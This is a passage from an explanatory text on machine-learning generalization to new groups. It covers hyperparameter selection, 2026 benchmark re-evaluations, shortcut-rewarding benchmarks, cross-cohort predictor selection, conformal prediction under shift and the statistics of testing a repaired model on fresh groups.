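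The rule for choosing settings mattered more than the choice of method. Choosing settings on the test domain raised ordinary training's score by about two points, so a paper that tuned its own method this way, but tuned its baseline without the test domain, could report a two-point gain from a method no better than ordinary training. The effect can be far larger on a single dataset. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in the training domains and misleads in the test domain. IRM scored 52.0% there and ordinary training 51.5% when settings were chosen using only the training domains, compared with 67.7% and 57.8% when they were chosen on the test domain. IRM's ten-point lead therefore depended on having labelled data from the new domain.

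Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that choosing them on the test domain is not a valid way to compare methods. The simpler of the two valid rules did better here, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the inner loop of held-out groups recommended earlier, because these datasets have few domains. With four, the inner loop trains on only two at a time, while a company with forty projects would lose much less of its training data by holding one out. Much of the gap also comes from Colored MNIST, without which the difference for ordinary training is about 1.5 points.

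Information about the test domain can also reach the model before any tuning starts. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that most studies begin with a network already trained on a large image collection, which may contain such information.

### Re-evaluations in 2026

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. They held out either a whole dataset or a phone position on the body. Their ordinary training already drew equally from each group in every batch, so the baseline included the simplest kind of reweighting. On held-out datasets, none of the 12 alternative objectives was significantly better than ordinary training, and several were significantly worse. On held-out positions, none differed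 significantly. Averaged across all the settings tried, group DRO was 1.6 points worse on held-out datasets and V-REx was 7.0 points worse.

Changes to the network helped more. A design that adapts its filters to each input raised accuracy on held-out datasets by a significant 1.4 points, and the best combination of changes raised it by 2.9 points. The 2.9-point gain is probably too high. Napoli and Borin tested all 260 combinations of 13 objectives, five ways of initialising the network and four designs, and ranked them by accuracy on the held-out data. Those measurements are noisy, so the top combination's lead is partly luck, as it was for the best of 16 deception probes.

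Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of data, such as video with sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, but their tables show larger gains in some cases. The method MOOSA, which adds side tasks such as predicting one kind of data from another, had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten multi-source comparisons. Its lead ranged from 1.0 points on judging sentiment to 8.3 points on diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). Another method, MBCD, did best in several comparisons on kitchen videos but came last on motor faults.

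Labelled data from the target would have helped far more. A network trained directly on such data diagnosed motor faults with 99.9% accuracy. If a factory can label some of its own recordings, doing so is probably a better use of its time than trying nine algorithms.

### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

These comparisons are based on the assumption that models using shortcuts will do worse on the held-out groups. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this isn't true of most such groups.

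Suppose the shape of a digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every group, while its colour gives the right label 90% of the time in one training group and 80% in another. A model that uses only colour does better in training than one that uses only shape. If colour is right 85% of the time in the held-out group, the colour model also scores higher on the test, with 85% against 75%. The test reveals the problem with relying on colour only if colour is right less than 75% of the time there. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that the misleading correlation has to reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data.

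When the condition holds, accuracy on familiar data no longer reliably predicts accuracy on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data still predicted accuracy on new data in most of the leading benchmarks they audited. They conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring resistance to shortcuts, and that this explains why ordinary training does so well on them.

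Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will also score well at a second hospital that takes its X-rays after treatment, but it will fail on undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need it.

If the argument is right, the ties in DomainBed are only weak evidence that the special methods fail against shortcuts or that ordinary training is safe. They remain good evidence about the kinds of change the benchmarks do contain. One weakness of the audit is that a benchmark that fails it as a whole may still contain a usable test. Later work by Salaudeen and colleagues on chest X-rays found large subsets of images on which better models did worse, even though the benchmark as a whole didn't appear to show this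 pattern.

The same reasoning suggests collecting training groups in which the shortcut points the other way, which requires no new algorithm. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments with this approach on Colored MNIST. With only the usual domains, standard methods did well where colour pointed the usual way and badly in the one domain where it was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual direction left a large gap between performance in the worst domain and in the typical one, but adding one with the reversed direction made the gap much smaller.

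### When the relationship differs between groups

If two groups follow different rules, no penalty on the loss can make one rule right for both. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that plain pooling is suboptimal here and that a model given information about the group can do strictly better. The information has to be available for a new group too, so a hospital's type or brand of equipment is useful, but its name is not.

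In the clot data, a blood test called D-dimer was by far the strongest additional input, but the 11 studies measured it by different methods, and its effect varied from study to study. Adding the method as an input might explain some of that variation. If no available input describes how the groups differ, the options are separate models or partial pooling, both of which need labelled cases from each group.

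De Jong and colleagues tried a different approach, which is to leave out inputs whose effects don't travel. Their procedure starts with a small model and tries adding each candidate input in turn. For each candidate, it runs a full held-out-group evaluation, measures the squared error in every held-out group and combines the errors by random-effects meta-analysis. It then adds the input with the lowest value of

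λ × (average error) + (1 − λ) × τ

where τ is the between-group variation in error and λ, chosen in advance, sets how much the average matters. It stops when no addition lowers the value. With λ = 1 it considers only the average, and with λ = 0 only the variation.

They tested it on the clot data and on 20 simulated cohorts with 10,873 people, designed to resemble real cohorts. The task in the simulated cohorts was to predict atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

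| Data and criterion | Average AUC | 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Clots, three starting inputs | 0.68 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Clots, average only (λ = 1) | 0.81 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Clots, both equally (λ = ½) | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Fibrillation, average only (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Fibrillation, both equally (λ = ½) | 0.62 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Fibrillation, variation only (λ = 0) | 0.58 | 0.51–0.65 |

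For fibrillation, considering only the variation across cohorts lowered the average AUC by 0.04 but raised the bottom of the prediction interval from 0.46 to 0.51. A new hospital could therefore expect a model no worse than guessing. The change wasn't worthwhile, because it left the model nearly useless everywhere. The procedure had dropped heart rate and blood pressure, which were useful predictors in some cohorts.

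For clots, weighting both equally did not lower the average AUC and narrowed the interval slightly, but the average calibration slope fell from 0.92 to 0.85, further from the ideal of 1. Every version still needed a local intercept, whose prediction intervals ran from about −1.5 to 1.5 for clots and −1.3 to 1.3 for fibrillation. The AUCs are probably a little too high, because the held-out groups used to calculate them had already been used to help choose the inputs.

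### Abstaining in place of repairing

A hospital could also leave the model unchanged and ignore its predictions when they are too uncertain. *Conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee. Researchers set aside some labelled patients for calibration and, for each one, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these numbers. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every outcome for which 1 minus the predicted probability is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.3, so a patient with a 10% predicted risk of death gets the set "survival", and one with a 40% risk gets "survival or death", which amounts to abstaining.

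If new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, the sets contain the true outcome about 90% of the time, however bad the model is. Patients at a new hospital come from a different population, so this guarantee no longer holds. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) measured the loss of reliability for models that predict death from sepsis using gene activity in blood. They held out each of four cohorts in turn, with 936 patients in total, of whom 248 died.

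| Inputs to a logistic regression | AUC | Coverage (target 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 7,660 genes | 0.548 | 0.564 |
| 50 pathway scores, each summarising many genes | 0.563 | 0.910 |
| Both | 0.549 | 0.564 |

With genes as inputs, the prediction sets contained the true outcome 56% of the time instead of 90%. Predicting survival for every patient would have been right 72% of the time on average across the four cohorts. The model was most misleading where abstention was supposed to help, because it made wrong predictions with confidence.

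The pathway model met its coverage target, but that is weak evidence that it is useful. A prediction set with both outcomes always contains the true one, so a weak model can reach the target by abstaining in this way. If its single-outcome answers were right 75% of the time, it would have to abstain for 64% of patients to reach coverage of 0.91. Overall coverage can also be high when coverage is poor for the patients who die, because they are the minority. In a separate test, Shukla and colleagues discarded the least confident predictions, and performance on the rest did not consistently improve.

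Coverage returned to near 90% for all three sets of inputs when the researchers calibrated on labelled patients from the held-out cohort. So abstention, like recalibration, needs labelled local patients. With 50 of them, coverage would typically be within about four percentage points of the target. The smallest cohort had only 35 patients, nine of whom died, so results for a single cohort are rough.

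### Testing the repair

Held-out groups become training data when their scores are used to choose a fix, so the repaired model needs to be tested on new groups that played no part in that choice. The company with forty projects could set ten aside before looking for a fix, and use the other thirty to diagnose the failure, try fixes and pick one. It would then freeze every choice, including the rule for any local correction, and score the old and repaired models once on the ten.

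If there are too few groups to set any aside, the team can repeat the whole search in every round, from diagnosis to final choice, as the inner loop does for settings. Different rounds may then choose different remedies. Repeating the search cannot remove the bias introduced if somebody chose the candidate remedies after seeing all the results.

A changed model also needs to be compared with ordinary training, even when there is a closely matched control. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method that rescales a network's features. Compared with a closely matched control, the method changed accuracy by +0.65, +1.04, −1.53 and +0.03 points on four benchmarks, a mixed result. Compared with ordinary training, it was less accurate on all four, by 1.01, 0.77, 1.69 and 2.96 points.

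Even four losses out of four were not statistically significant. If the method made no difference, each result could equally well have had the opposite sign. Two of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sign patterns are as one-sided as the one observed, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. Running more random seeds doesn't help, because there are still only four independent datasets. The paper also tested whether the two methods were equivalent to within one point and could not show that they were. With ten fresh projects, the repaired model must win at least nine for a simple sign test to be significant (p = 0.02), since eight wins give p = 0.11. A test that uses the size of the differences can detect an improvement with fewer wins.

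The results should include each group's difference as well as the average, because a repair can help some groups and hurt others, as happened with Fomin's detector and with the balanced hospital data. A table with one row per fresh group, giving the scores before and after the repair and the difference with its interval, lets each hospital or project see whether the repair helped or hurt it. Groups that got worse can keep the old model, as long as that decision is based on different data from those used for the table's scores.
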